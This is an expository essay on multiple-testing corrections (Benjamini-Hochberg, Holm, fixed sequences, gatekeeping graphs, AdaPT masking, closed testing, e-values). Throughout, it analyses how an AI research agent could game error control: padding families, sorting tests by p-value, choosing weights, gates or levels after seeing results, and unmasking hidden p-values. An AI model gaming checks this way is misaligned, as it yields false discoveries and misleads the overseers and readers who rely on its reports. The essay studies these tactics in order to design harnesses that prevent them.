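Leek (2015), on the blog Simply Statistics, showed how much a test's q-value can depend on the other tests in its family, which Leek calls its "testing partners". The q-value is roughly the smallest estimated FDR at which an analyst would call a given test significant. In Leek's example, a p-value of 0.8 gets a q-value above 0.99 when most of the other tests are of true nulls, but a q-value of 0.0001 when it is tested alongside a great many real effects with tiny p-values.

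P-values from true nulls spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those from strong effects cluster near 0. To estimate the share of true nulls, the method counts the p-values above some point, say 0.5, and divides by the number expected there if every null were true. It then multiplies BH's estimate of the share of discoveries that are false by this fraction. If nearly all the p-values are tiny, the fraction is close to zero, and so is every q-value in the family.

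In the padded trial with 90 known effects, three of the 100 p-values exceed 0.5, where 50 would be expected if every null were true, so the estimated share of true nulls is 3/50 = 6%. At a cutoff of 0.76, the estimated number of false discoveries is 0.06 × 100 × 0.76 = 4.6 among 99 rejections, or 4.6%. The simple version of the method therefore counts nine of the ten treatment outcomes as discoveries, including the one with a p-value of 0.76.

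Leek calls doing this on purpose "cheating", but defends the property itself for a set of related hypotheses. If almost every test in such a set finds an effect, that is some evidence about the rest. This defence holds only if the tests are related. A result about height and weight, for example, is not evidence about whether a treatment works, but the calculation does not check whether the tests are related.

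### Altering p-values is a different attack

BH is also fragile when someone changes the p-values. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (Chen, Szechtman and Seri, 2025) studies an attacker who sees all the p-values, knows which nulls are true, and can change a few of the p-values before BH runs.

BH finds the largest i for which i p-values lie within the i-th threshold. To exploit this, the attacker finds the largest rank at which BH is one p-value short, then moves a large p-value from a true null below that rank's threshold. BH now rejects everything up to that rank, which often includes other true nulls whose p-values the attacker didn't change.

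Chen and colleagues simulated 1,000 independent tests with 900 true nulls and a level of 0.10, so the FDR without tampering is 9%. Altering a single p-value raised it to 99% when the 100 real effects were too weak to distinguish from nulls, because BH usually rejects nothing in that case without tampering and the altered p-value becomes the only discovery. The FDR was 75% when the real effects shifted the test statistic by one standard deviation and 14% when they shifted it by two. Altering ten p-values raised these last two figures to 84% and 36%.

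The effect was milder on credit card fraud data, where each test set held 1,000 transactions, 100 of them fraudulent. Altering one p-value raised the average share of discoveries that were false from 9% to 10%, and altering ten raised it to 23%.

An agent can pad its family without falsifying anything, so a harness that recomputes every p-value from the raw data would confirm every number in the padded log. The same harness would catch Chen and colleagues' attacker, which alters p-values. Changing one p-value does the most damage when BH would otherwise find little, whereas padding relies on a large supply of strong effects. Tampering also pushes the FDR above its stated level, while padding lowers the FDR, so an auditor who checks only the overall FDR would see nothing wrong with a padded family.

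### What an error rate describes

To prevent splitting and padding, someone has to decide which tests belong together. Statistical theory doesn't settle this, partly because statisticians disagree about what an error rate describes.

In the error-statistical approach, which the philosopher Deborah Mayo developed, the rate describes everything the analyst did. The 64% chance of a false discovery across 20 tests therefore applies even if the paper mentions only one of them. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, argues that the rate should instead describe the inference that the analyst formally reports. The right correction then depends on the wording of the claim. In the ten-outcome trial it would work like this:

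- "The treatment changes the first outcome" concerns one null hypothesis. Its threshold is 0.05 however many other tests the agent ran, so 0.008 passes.
- "The treatment changes at least one of the ten outcomes" could be triggered by any of ten results. Each test needs the corrected threshold of 0.005, and 0.008 fails.
- "The treatment changes all ten outcomes" requires every test to pass. Each can use 0.05, because extra tests only make the claim harder to reach, and the claim fails.

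The dispute is about claims that name a single outcome. An agent that tests ten outcomes and names the one with the smallest p-value will report a significant result in 40% of trials of useless treatments. Rubin is right that a test of an outcome named beforehand has a 5% error rate, even if the agent also tests nine others, but this agent chooses the outcome after seeing the p-values.

Rubin accepts that leaving out null results can bias the broader conclusions people draw, but doesn't count this as a higher error rate. That definition may be defensible, but it is unusable as a rule for an agent, because the agent writes the conclusion and could therefore choose its own correction.

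### Families by research question

Rubin's distinction suggests grouping results into one family when any one of them would let the agent write the same headline. If any of ten outcomes could support the headline "the treatment works", all ten belong together. A separate question, such as whether the treatment damages the liver, can have its own family if the report answers it separately.

Grouping tests by question matches how people use results. It also keeps irrelevant tests out, so known effects involving height and weight cannot make it easier to declare the treatment outcomes significant. Benjamini and Bogomolov cite Efron's 2008 argument for controlling the error rate separately in each family, and they think an average error rate across families is often easier to interpret than a single pooled rate.

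The weakness of grouping by question is that one question can easily be split into several. "Does the treatment improve health?" can become separate questions about the heart, the kidneys and mood, each of which sounds reasonable. In the simulated employment trial described earlier, the nine outcomes at two dates could count as one question, nine or 18. Grouping by question therefore works only if someone other than the agent writes the questions down before the data arrive. The report should also state how many questions there were, because a reader who acts on any positive answer still faces the combined error rate.

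### Families by decision

A company testing a product change often knows exactly what it will do with the results, and that planned decision can define the family. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, argues this using Spotify's experimentation platform as an example. A typical experiment has a few success metrics, at least one of which must improve before the company releases the change. It also has guardrail metrics, all of which must show that the change does no unacceptable harm.

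Counting two success metrics and ten guardrails as one family gives 12 tests and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/12 ≈ 0.004. Schultzberg argues that the family should contain only the two success metrics, which raises the threshold to 0.05/2 = 0.025. A useless change can be released only if a success metric gives a false positive, and each extra success metric adds another chance of that. An extra guardrail is another condition the change must meet, so it cannot make a mistaken release more likely.

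A change could improve a success metric and seriously harm something else, so Schultzberg is too quick to say that releasing it is correct when the metric has truly improved but a guardrail passed by mistake. The guardrail's own test protects against this if the company must reject the hypothesis of unacceptable harm at 0.05. A truly harmful change then passes that guardrail at most 5% of the time, and adding other guardrails cannot raise this figure. A rule that only blocks changes showing significant harm gives no such protection, because a small or noisy experiment will usually not show significant harm. An agent that controls the sample size or the choice of guardrails could exploit this.

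Which tests belong in the family also depends on the decision being made. Schultzberg notes that a decision to abort an experiment needs a correction across all the metrics, because a false alarm on any of them could stop the experiment.

I find this the most convincing way to draw a family when the decision rule exists beforehand. But the result depends on which outcomes are labeled success metrics. If the first two outcomes in the ten-outcome trial had been the planned success metrics, the threshold would be 0.025 and both 0.008 and 0.021 would pass. If the fourth and fifth had been chosen instead, nothing would pass. An agent that assigns the labels after seeing the p-values is in effect pruning its family. Exploratory research often has no decision to build a family around, so the agent would have to make one up.

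### The whole log as one family

The simplest rule puts every logged test in one family. Because the agent doesn't choose how to group the tests, it can't split the logged tests into smaller families or leave some out. An auditor can also check the count without judging which tests are related.

Under this rule, a robustness check or a test of the data's quality increases the correction as much as a new attempt at a discovery does, so an agent has a reason to run fewer checks. Gunsilius and colleagues explain why the correction is often too large. Bonferroni over K tests multiplies each p-value by K, which is close to the right average correction only for an agent that reports a small p-value whenever it can find one. An agent that often reports the same analysis whatever the result needs a much smaller correction for that analysis. Holm's correction over Sol's log raised the p-value of its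 minimum-wage finding from 0.027 to 0.70, while a correction based on how strongly Sol's choice depended on the result raised it only to 0.053.

The log also omits analyses that the agent would have run on different data. A harness can deal with this by setting the maximum number of tests in advance and correcting for that maximum, even if the agent stops early.

Finally, how well the rule works depends on the correction applied to the log. If that correction is BH, putting every test into one family helps an agent that pads the log. An agent can also split its family without appearing to if it can open a new log or hand tests to a second agent with its own log.

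### One budget for every test

A fixed total budget makes the grouping irrelevant. Give test i a charge αᵢ, the part of the error budget that it uses up, and reject its null hypothesis if pᵢ ≤ αᵢ. Require all the charges in the project to add up to at most 0.05. Bonferroni's argument then gives

P(at least one false discovery) ≤ sum of αᵢ over the true nulls ≤ 0.05,

however the tests depend on one another. The families don't appear anywhere in this calculation.

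In the ten-outcome trial, dividing the 0.05 error budget equally gives each test a threshold of 0.005. Splitting the outcomes into families doesn't change that threshold, because each family's share of the budget is proportional to its size. Two families of five get 0.025 each, ten families of one get 0.005 each, and families of three and seven get 0.015 and 0.035. Each split still allows 0.005 per test, so the outcome with a p-value of 0.008 fails in every case.

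Padding the family with known effects doesn't help either, because adding ten of them, with equal shares of alpha for all tests, would cut every threshold to 0.0025. Dropping discoveries from the report doesn't weaken the guarantee, which is true of any method that controls the FWER.

The same sum shows what went wrong with the agent that tested outcomes one at a time and corrected for the number run so far. Its thresholds were 0.05, 0.05/2, 0.05/3 and so on down to 0.05/10, which add up to 0.146, almost three times the 0.05 allowed.

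The significance thresholds don't have to be equal. An agent could give three promising outcomes 0.01 each and split the remaining 0.02 among the other seven, about 0.0029 each. If the first outcome were one of the three, its p-value of 0.008 would pass. This is fair if the agent sets the thresholds before seeing any p-values, because the lower thresholds for the other seven outcomes offset the higher ones. If the agent raises the thresholds for outcomes it already knows have small p-values, the guarantee no longer holds.

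The agent can also run Holm's method within each family, using the family's share of the budget as its level. The overall limit still holds, since the shares add up to 0.05. But the grouping again affects the results slightly, because the part of the budget assigned to a rejected null passes only to other tests in the same family. Running Holm's method once over the whole project avoids this.

This approach misses discoveries that BH, used honestly, would make when many effects are real. Somebody also has to decide how much work one budget covers. An agent that divides its work into ten projects and receives 0.05 for each has recreated the ten families of one test each, with the same 40% chance of a false discovery if each project tests one true null. So the harness has to issue the budgets, and the agent must not be able to get a new one by starting a new project.

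## Fixing the order of tests

Dividing a significance level of 0.05 equally among ten outcomes leaves 0.005 for each. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this division if the outcomes can be ranked before the data arrive. It tests them in that order, each at the full 0.05, and stops at the first result that isn't significant.

### Each test at the full 0.05

1. Write down the hypotheses in order before seeing any data.
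2. Test the first at 0.05.
3. If its p-value is at most 0.05, reject that null hypothesis and test the next one, again at 0.05.
4. Stop at the first p-value above 0.05. That null hypothesis and all the later ones survive, however small the later p-values are.

This procedure controls the FWER. If none of the nulls is true, a false discovery is impossible. Otherwise, call the first true null in the list T. The analyst cannot reject any later true null without first rejecting T, so a false discovery can occur only if T's p-value is at or below 0.05. Because the order was fixed in advance, T is one particular test, and a valid p-value from a true null falls that low at most 5% of the time.

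The argument holds whatever the dependence between the tests. It also shows that padding the front of the list with known effects is useless, because a known effect passes and the next test is still run at 0.05, as it would have been without the padding.

One badly chosen test near the top of the list can keep everything below it from counting as significant. In an FDA example, the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and the second has 0.001. The second doesn't count as significant, though it would have under Bonferroni. Skipping over the failed endpoint would raise the error rate from 5% to 9.75% with two independent true nulls. Even when every effect is real, the analyst may not reach the end of a long list. If each of ten independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting its effect, the analyst reaches the tenth only 13% of the time.

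### Gatekeeping

Gatekeeping applies the same idea to groups of hypotheses. A trial might have a primary family, used to judge whether the treatment works, and a secondary family of further benefits. With a serial gate, the analyst tests the secondary family only after rejecting every null in the primary one. With a parallel gate, one rejection is enough, but the primary tests have to split the budget, and only the shares from rejected nulls carry over to the secondary family.

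An agent can gain discoveries by picking the gate after seeing the p-values. Suppose that in the trial with ten outcomes, the primary family contains the outcomes with p-values of 0.008 and 0.12, and the secondary family contains the outcome with 0.021. A serial gate requires both primary outcomes to pass at 0.05. The second fails, so the trial has no discoveries. A parallel gate tests each primary outcome at 0.025. The first passes, and its 0.025 is then used to test the secondary outcome, which also passes, so the trial has two discoveries.

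### Passing the budget along a graph

In 2009, Bretz and colleagues published a graphical method that includes fixed sequences, Holm's method and many gatekeeping schemes as special cases. Each hypothesis is a point on a diagram and starts with a share of the 0.05 significance level. Weighted arrows connect the points, and the weights on the arrows leaving each point add up to 1. When the analyst rejects a hypothesis, its share is split among the hypotheses its arrows point to, in proportion to the weights.

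Here is a graph for three of the trial's outcomes: A (p = 0.008), B (p = 0.034) and C (p = 0.12). A and B start with 0.025 each, and C starts with 0. Each outcome passes half its share to each of the other two.

| Stage | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Threshold for C | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 | A passes |
| After rejecting A | – | 0.0375 | 0.0125 | B passes |
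| After rejecting B | – | – | 0.05 | C fails |

Once A leaves the graph, the arrows that pointed to it need a new destination. If gⱼₖ is the weight of the arrow from j to k, removing i changes it to

(gⱼₖ + gⱼᵢgᵢₖ) / (1 − gⱼᵢgᵢⱼ).

For the arrow from B to C, this is (0.5 + 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 1, so B's whole share now passes to C. Holm's method would have stopped after A on the same three outcomes, since 0.034 exceeds 0.025.

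The method controls the FWER because the shares never add up to more than 0.05, and rejecting one hypothesis never lowers the threshold of another. Before the first false discovery, the analyst has rejected only false nulls, so the thresholds of the true nulls are no higher than they would be if the analyst had rejected every false null. The graph fixes those upper limits in advance, and they add up to at most 0.05, so Bonferroni's argument applies. More formally, *Optimizing Graphical Procedures for Multiplicity Control in a Confirmatory Clinical Trial* (2019) calls the method a shortcut to closed testing, in which an analyst rejects a hypothesis only after rejecting every combination of hypotheses that contains it.

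The FDA notes that, with a fixed graph, the final rejections are the same no matter which eligible hypothesis is tested first. An agent can gain only by changing the starting shares or the arrows.

### Sorting by p-value

The crudest way to game a fixed sequence is to look at the p-values and order the tests from smallest to largest. In the ten-outcome trial, 0.008, 0.021 and 0.034 then pass before 0.12 ends the sequence, which gives three discoveries. The honest analysis with Bonferroni, Holm or BH gave none. With these p-values, a random order would have given a 30% chance of at least one discovery and a 1 in 120 chance of all three.

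Testing in sorted order rejects exactly the nulls with p-values up to 0.05, so it is the same as no correction. With ten independent true nulls, the chance of a false discovery is 40%. The proof fails because T is now whichever test happened to give the smallest p-value, rather than one particular test.

Holm's method also sorts the p-values, so the two can look alike in a log. But Holm's method compares the smallest of ten p-values with 0.005, and this stricter first threshold compensates for the sorting.

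### Weaker hints about the p-values

An agent can do much of the same damage without sorting on the final p-values. Suppose it runs a pilot analysis on half of the patients, ranks the ten outcomes by their pilot p-values, and then tests them in that order on all of the patients. If all ten nulls are true and the tests are independent, the chance of a false discovery is about 21% (for two-sided tests with normally distributed statistics). The top-ranked outcome got its low pilot p-value by chance, and the final test reuses the data that produced it. If the agent had tested only the other half of the patients, the chance would have been 5%.

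A correlated outcome leaks information in the same way. The pilot statistic in that example has a correlation of about 0.71 with the final one. If the agent ranks 12-month outcomes by their 6-month results, and the two sets of statistics have the same correlation, the error rate is again about 21%. At a correlation of 0.5, it is about 13%. The agent has not looked at the p-values it then tests in either case.

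With a graph, the agent can redraw an arrow partway through testing. Suppose the plan for A, B and C sent all of A's share to C. After A passes, B and C each have 0.025, and both fail. If the agent then redirects A's arrow to B, B has the full 0.05 and passes with its p-value of 0.034. Now suppose A is a real effect that is sure to pass, while B and C are independent true nulls. Fixing either arrow in advance keeps the chance of a false discovery to at most 5%, but an agent that chooses the arrow after seeing the p-values gets one whenever B's p-value is at most 0.05 or C's is at most 0.025, which happens 7.4% of the time.

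### What may set the order

The order can depend on any information that doesn't help predict the p-values of the true nulls. This includes theory, the seriousness of the outcomes, the cost of measuring them, and results from earlier, separate patients. Basing the order on a poor theory makes testing stop early, but it doesn't raise the error rate.

Some information from the same data is also safe. *AdaPT* (Lei and Fithian, 2016) gives the example of an outcome's variance computed without regard to which group each person was in, which can indicate how sensitive a test will be without showing which way the treatment pushed the outcome. The paper also describes a search for which of 22,283 genes respond to a low dose of a drug. Researchers ranked the genes by comparing a higher dose with the pooled control and low-dose samples. The ranking used the low-dose measurements, but pooling hid the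 difference between low dose and control that the p-values would test. Methods that use such a ranking can find hundreds of genes where BH finds none. When Lei and Fithian shuffled the order, most of their own method's extra discoveries disappeared, as they should if the ranking was informative and the method wasn't overfitting.

An AI agent that orders its hypotheses by "theory" may have read published analyses of the dataset it is about to test. Sonnet, for example, sometimes named the famous study behind the minimum-wage data. An agent that ranks hypotheses from memory may be ranking them by their results on the same data, even though its log contains a plan written before any test.

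### What regulators require in advance

Drug regulators faced this problem long before AI agents did. The FDA wants the endpoints, the analyses and the order of testing settled before results exist. For a graph, this must include the starting shares and the weights on the arrows. The FDA allows some new analyses if the company adds them before analysing the data and adjusts the correction to match.

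The European counterpart, *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (EMEA, now the EMA, 2002), requires companies to specify the order of tests in the trial's protocol. They can't make a confirmatory claim for the first outcome that fails or for any outcome after it. The order may follow time, the seriousness of the outcomes or the investigator's interests. This wide choice is mathematically sound because any order works if it is chosen before anyone sees the results.

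EMEA also advises companies to use Bonferroni or a similarly conservative correction for multiple tests they did not foresee. If the main objective fails but the treatment appears to reduce deaths, the company needs a further study before it can claim the benefit. This rule is hard to follow when the result looks important, and an agent under pressure to report discoveries would have a strong incentive to move deaths to the top of the list of tests.

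A draft European guideline followed 15 years after the first paper. RAPS's *European Regulatory Roundup* reports that the draft still makes secondary claims depend on success with the primary endpoint. Slides from EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, list another revision among regulators' short-term work.

A protocol protects a trial partly because the patients' results don't exist when the company writes it. A research agent often receives a finished dataset, so a dated plan proves little unless the agent had no access to the data when it wrote the plan (a later section covers withholding data). The agent must also file only one plan. If it files ten, each with a different outcome first, and later cites the one that worked, the error rate is back to 40%.

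### Choosing the order while looking

Prespecification also restricts honest analysts, who often learn during an analysis which hypotheses are promising. Two methods let them use what they learn. Both hide part of every p-value, show the analyst the rest, and use the hidden part to decide which hypotheses to reject.

Lei and Fithian's method, AdaPT, controls the FDR. The analyst sees each p-value as a pair, p and 1 − p, without knowing which is real, so 0.01 appears as "0.01 or 0.99". For a true null with an evenly spread p-value, the two are equally likely. The analyst can therefore use the pairs and any background knowledge to drop unpromising hypotheses, but cannot favour true nulls whose p-values are small by chance.

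In its general form, AdaPT starts with every hypothesis as a candidate. A harness counts R, the candidates with p-values up to 0.5, and A, those with p-values above 0.5. True nulls fall on either side of 0.5 equally often, so A estimates how many of the R are false discoveries, and their estimated share is (1 + A)/R. If this exceeds the target, the analyst drops some candidates, sees their real p-values and tries again.

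Suppose an agent tests 200 hypotheses with a target of 5%:

- At the start, 120 p-values are small and 80 are large, so the estimate is 81/120, or 68%.
- The agent drops 140 candidates with unremarkable pairs such as "0.42 or 0.58". That leaves 52 small and 8 large, for an estimate of 9/52, or 17%.
- Using what it has learned from the revealed p-values, it drops 15 more. That leaves 44 small and 1 large, for an estimate of 2/44, or 4.5%. It stops and rejects the 44.

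The agent may use any method to choose what to drop, and Lei and Fithian don't require the analyst to explain or even fully understand it. That suits an AI agent, whose stated reasons may be unreliable. Hiding half of the information also harms the estimates less than one might expect. In Lei and Fithian's gene data, estimates from masked p-values were almost perfectly correlated with estimates from the full ones by the time the method reached a useful error level. A later version, *AdaPT-GMM* (2021), can leave some of the larger p-values unmasked throughout.

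AdaPT needs many tests, however. Its estimate can never fall below 1 divided by the number of rejections, so a target of 5% requires at least 20 rejections. It therefore could not reject anything in the ten-outcome trial.

### Masking for the familywise error rate

Knowing that a p-value is below 0.5 says little about whether one particular discovery is false, so controlling the FWER needs a different mask. Duan, Ramdas and Wasserman (2020), in *Familywise Error Rate Control by Interactive Unmasking*, divide the p-values at a much lower point, p\*, with a default of about half the error level. For a level of 0.05, p\* is 0.025. The hidden part says only whether the p-value is below p\*. The visible part is

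g = min{p, (1 − p) × p\*/(1 − p\*)},

which matches each small p-value with a large one. This is how some of the trial's p-values would look under both masks:

| Real p-value | What AdaPT shows | What the familywise mask shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0.008 or 0.992 | 0.008 or 0.688 |
| 0.021 | 0.021 or 0.979 | 0.021 or 0.181 |
| 0.034 | 0.034 or 0.966 | 0.025 or 0.034 |
| 0.58 | 0.42 or 0.58 | 0.011 or 0.58 |
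| 0.91 | 0.09 or 0.91 | 0.002 or 0.91 |

The familywise mask makes the outcome with a p-value of 0.91 look the most promising of the ten. For a true null, though, the larger of the two possible p-values is the real one 97.5% of the time, whatever the two values are.

The analyst again drops candidates one at a time and sees the real p-value of each. If L is the number of remaining candidates with p-values at or above p\*, the estimated FWER is 1 − (1 − p\*)^(L+1). The formula comes from coin flips. If a coin lands heads 2.5% of the time and someone flips it until the second tails, the chance of at least one head is 1 − 0.975² = 4.9%. With p\* = 2.5%, the analyst can therefore keep the estimated FWER below 5% by stopping when only one remaining p-value is at or above p\* and rejecting the null hypotheses for the other remaining candidates.

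In the ten-outcome trial, an agent with no background knowledge would drop the outcomes with the largest visible values first. It would drop the outcome with p = 0.021 early and the one with p = 0.008 later, and finish with no discoveries. If earlier trials had pointed to those two outcomes, the agent could keep them, drop the others until only one large p-value remained, and then reject both nulls. Bonferroni would also reject both if the agent had used the earlier trials to split the whole error budget between those two outcomes, at 0.025 each, so the gain comes from the earlier evidence and depends on its quality.

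### How an agent can see through the mask

Both guarantees hold only while the p-values stay masked. An agent with the raw data can recompute every p-value and drop the large ones. If it does this with ten independent true nulls, Duan and colleagues' method makes a false discovery whenever any p-value is below 0.025, which happens 22% of the time.

AdaPT fails much worse. With 100 true nulls, about 50 p-values fall below 0.5. If the agent drops nearly all the tests with p-values above 0.5, the estimated false discovery proportion falls below 5% and AdaPT returns about 50 discoveries, all of them false. Testing at 0.05 with no correction would have produced about five. An effect estimate, a confidence interval or a plot of the two groups can reveal the hidden part just as well as the p-value can.

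Duplicate tests can also reveal the hidden part of a p-value. Suppose the agent logs every outcome twice, under slightly different names. When it drops one copy, it sees that copy's real p-value and so learns the hidden part of the other's. With ten true nulls, this gives the same 22% error rate, although the agent never touches the raw data. The proofs exclude this case by assuming that the p-values of true nulls are independent of one another and of the non-null p-values. Lei and Fithian warn that with dependent p-values, AdaPT can mistake random variation shared by neighbouring hypotheses for a real signal.

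AdaPT also needs p-values that are more than just valid. For a true null, a p-value near 0 must be no more likely than its mirror image near 1. Lei and Fithian give an example of a valid p-value that breaks this rule, equal to 0.1 with probability 10% and to 1 otherwise. If an agent ran 400 such tests of true nulls, about 40 would appear as "0.1 or 0.9" and the rest as "0 or 1". Since 0.9 never occurs, the agent would know that all 40 p-values were 0.1. If it kept only those, AdaPT would estimate the false discovery proportion at 1/40, or 2.5%, even though all 40 discoveries would be false. Permutation tests and many standard one-sided tests meet the condition, so a harness that uses masking should choose the tests as well as hide the results.

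## Fixing the correction method and the error level

Even when the family of tests and their order are fixed, an agent can wait to see the p-values before choosing the correction, the test weights and the error level. Some of these late choices are harmless, but others are as bad as having no correction.

### When choosing late costs nothing

Holm's method rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects, and its FWER is at most 5%. An agent can therefore run both, look at the results and report either list without raising the FWER above 5%, because any false discovery on the reported list is also on Holm's list. The same is true of any set of methods in which one valid method always rejects everything that the others reject.

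The argument works for the FWER but not for the FDR. BH rejects everything that Holm's method rejects, so these two are nested as well. But suppose BH makes ten discoveries, one of them false, and Holm's method keeps two of the ten, including the false one. Switching to Holm's list raises the false share from 10% to 50%. If an agent runs both methods at 0.05 and reports whichever list it prefers, the FDR is only guaranteed to be at most 0.10, the sum of the two error levels.

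### When the errors add up

When each of two methods can reject hypotheses that the other doesn't, choosing between them after seeing the p-values can raise even the FWER. Suppose one fixed sequence tests outcome A and then B, and another tests B and then A. Each has an FWER of at most 5%. An agent that has seen the p-values can pick the sequence that starts with the smaller p-value. If both nulls are true and the tests are independent, it then makes a false discovery 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time.

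An agent that chooses its correction method after seeing the p-values can raise its false-positive rate without looking suspicious. Suppose an agent tests ten independent true nulls and can choose between Holm's method and a fixed sequence written down before the data arrived, both at the 5% level. Holm's method produces a false discovery if any p-value is at most 0.005, and the sequence produces one if its first p-value is at most 0.05. At least one of these happens 9.2% of the time, so the agent can report a false discovery almost twice as often as the 5% level allows.

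If an agent chooses its correction method after seeing the results, the error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the methods it could choose from. A harness can therefore offer k methods and keep the error rate at or below 5% by running each at 0.05/k. Running the two opposite sequences at 0.025 each lowers the rate to 4.9%.

Weighting gives an agent many more methods to choose from, because every way of dividing the 0.05 among the tests is a separate method. An agent that sees the p-values first can assign the whole 0.05 to the test with the smallest one. With ten independent true nulls, this raises the error rate to 40%, the same as with no correction.

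The agent can also spread the weights so that they look less contrived. In the trial with ten outcomes, charges of 0.008 and 0.021 are just enough for the two smallest p-values to pass, which leaves 0.021 to spread over the other eight outcomes. All ten charges add to exactly 0.05, so an auditor who checks only the total will find nothing wrong.

### Raising the level

In the ten-outcome trial, raising the level for BH from 0.05 to 0.10 gives the agent one discovery instead of none. The same increase has a larger effect in the heart attack trial, where BH's discoveries among the 15 events rise from four to nine, according to *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026).

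*Flexible control of the median of the false discovery proportion* (Hemerik, Solari and Goeman, 2022) uses a researcher who finds nothing at 0.05 and would like to try 0.10 as an example of what BH does not permit.

If all the nulls are true, an agent that tests at 0.05 and always falls back to 0.10 when nothing passes is as likely to report at least one false positive as an agent that tests at 0.10 from the start. Labelling its successes at 0.05 as "5%" overstates how strict the agent was, because it would have moved to 0.10 if the first attempt had failed. Without a limit at 0.10, it can keep raising the level until something passes.

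### Closed testing

Some procedures do let an analyst choose late. Most of them build on closed testing, which controls the FWER by testing combinations of hypotheses as well as single ones. The following example applies it to a trial with three outcomes, A, B and C, whose p-values are 0.008, 0.034 and 0.12.

1. List every combination: A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC. The null hypothesis for BC is that the treatment affects neither B nor C.
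2. Test each combination at 0.05, using a test chosen in advance.
3. Reject the null for A only if the tests reject every combination that contains A, which means A, AB, AC and ABC. Do the same for B and C.

The table shows the results of testing each combination with Bonferroni and with Fisher's combination test. The Fisher results assume that the p-values are independent.

| Combination | Smallest p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Bonferroni | Fisher p-value | Fisher |
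|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.008 | 0.0167 | rejects | 0.002 | rejects |
| AB | 0.008 | 0.025 | rejects | 0.003 | rejects |
| AC | 0.008 | 0.025 | rejects | 0.008 | rejects |
| BC | 0.034 | 0.025 | fails | 0.027 | rejects |
| A | 0.008 | 0.05 | rejects | 0.008 | rejects |
| B | 0.034 | 0.05 | rejects | 0.034 | rejects |
| C | 0.12 | 0.05 | fails | 0.12 | fails |

Closed testing with Bonferroni, which is Holm's method, makes A the only discovery. It cannot reject B because it does not reject BC. With Fisher's test instead, A and B are both discoveries.

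One of the combinations consists of exactly the true nulls, and its test wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time. When that test does not reject, step 3 rejects no true null, because each one belongs to that combination. The chance of rejecting even one true null is therefore at most 5%.

The agent could still look at the table and then claim that it had always planned to use Fisher's test. That would be the same shopping among methods as before, so someone has to fix the tests for the combinations before the data arrive. Closed testing leaves open how the analyst uses the results.

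### Bounds for any list the analyst picks

The tests of the combinations contain more information than the list of individual discoveries. In 2011 Goeman and Solari, building on earlier work by Genovese and Wasserman, used them to put an upper bound on the number of false discoveries in any list. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2026) restates the bound. For a list R, it is the largest number of R's members that belong to any single combination that its test failed to reject. With 95% confidence, R contains no more false discoveries than this.

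In the three-outcome trial with Bonferroni, the surviving combinations are BC and C. The list AB shares only outcome B with BC, so at most one of its two outcomes is a false discovery. In the list BC, both outcomes could be false discoveries.

With 95% probability, the bounds hold for all possible lists at once, so an agent may choose its list for any reason after seeing every p-value. The proof is the same as before. If the test of the true nulls does not reject them, the set of true nulls is one of the surviving combinations, and its count is the actual number of false discoveries in the list.

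The bounds can show that a list contains at least one real effect even when no individual null can be rejected. The ten-outcome trial has 1,023 combinations of outcomes. If the plan had named Fisher's test and the outcomes were independent, closed testing would not reject any single null, but it would reject every combination that contains all three outcomes with the smallest p-values. The agent could therefore report that the treatment affects at least one of those three, even though it picked them after seeing the results. It could not say the same of the first two alone. With Bonferroni as the test, the combination of all ten is not rejected, so the bounds do not establish an effect in any list.

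Hemerik, Solari and Goeman allow more discoveries by bounding the number of false ones with 50% confidence instead of 95%. Like AdaPT's mirror images, their method relies on a true null being about as likely to have a p-value below 0.05 as above 0.95. For one threshold t fixed in advance, the number of p-values at or above 1 − t is therefore a 50% bound on the false discoveries among those at or below t. To let the analyst choose t later, they raise the bounds so that all of them hold simultaneously over a range of thresholds that the analyst must fix beforehand. An agent that finds nothing with a target false share of 5% may then move to 10%.

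50% confidence is low, though. Three of the trial's ten p-values are below 0.05 and none is above 0.95, so at that single threshold the bound is zero false discoveries out of three. If all ten null hypotheses were true and the tests independent, an agent would still get at least one discovery with a bound of zero false discoveries 25% of the time. Hemerik and colleagues suggest that an analyst could test the global null first, which would prevent most of these reports.

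### E-values

Statisticians replace p-values with e-values to get similar freedom for the FDR and for the error level itself. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It can be read as the payoff of a one-dollar bet against the null at fair odds, so a large e-value is evidence against the null.

An analyst can test at level α by rejecting the null hypothesis when the e-value is at least 1/α, so a level of 0.05 requires an e-value of at least 20. This limits false positives because an e-value averages at most 1 when the null is true. If it reached 20 more than 5% of the time, its average would exceed 1.

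Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain why this threshold stays valid when the analyst chooses the level late, while a p-value's does not. An e-value of 25 lets the analyst reject at 0.05 or 0.04 no matter when they pick the level, but a p-value of 0.04 allows rejection at 0.05 only if they specified 0.05 in advance. Ramdas and Wang also prove that an e-value can match or beat any family of tests that stays valid under a late choice of level, so e-values are in effect the only option.

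E-values are also easy to combine, because the average of several e-values is itself an e-value. This holds even when the e-values depend on one another, since the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. The average of several p-values is not, in general, a p-value.

### The e-Closure Principle

The e-Closure Principle is closed testing with e-values in place of tests. For every combination S of hypotheses, the analyst constructs an e-value e(S) against the claim that all of S is null. The average of the individual e-values in S will do. The analyst may then report a list R at level α if, for every S,

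e(S) ≥ (share of R that belongs to S) / α.

If S were exactly the set of true nulls, the share of R that belongs to S would be the false share of R. So for the actual set of true nulls, every permitted list has a false share of at most α times one particular e-value. That e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most α, even for the worst permitted list. Xu and colleagues also prove the converse, that any procedure that controls the FDR is a special case of this one for some set of e-values.

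A small example comes from Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Bringing closure to FDR control*. Three hypotheses have e-values of 60, 39 and 11, and the level is 0.05. To report all three, the analyst checks that

- each e-value is at least 20 × 1/3 = 6.7, and the smallest is 11
- each pair averages at least 20 × 2/3 = 13.3, and the smallest pair averages 25
- all three average at least 20, and they average 36.7.

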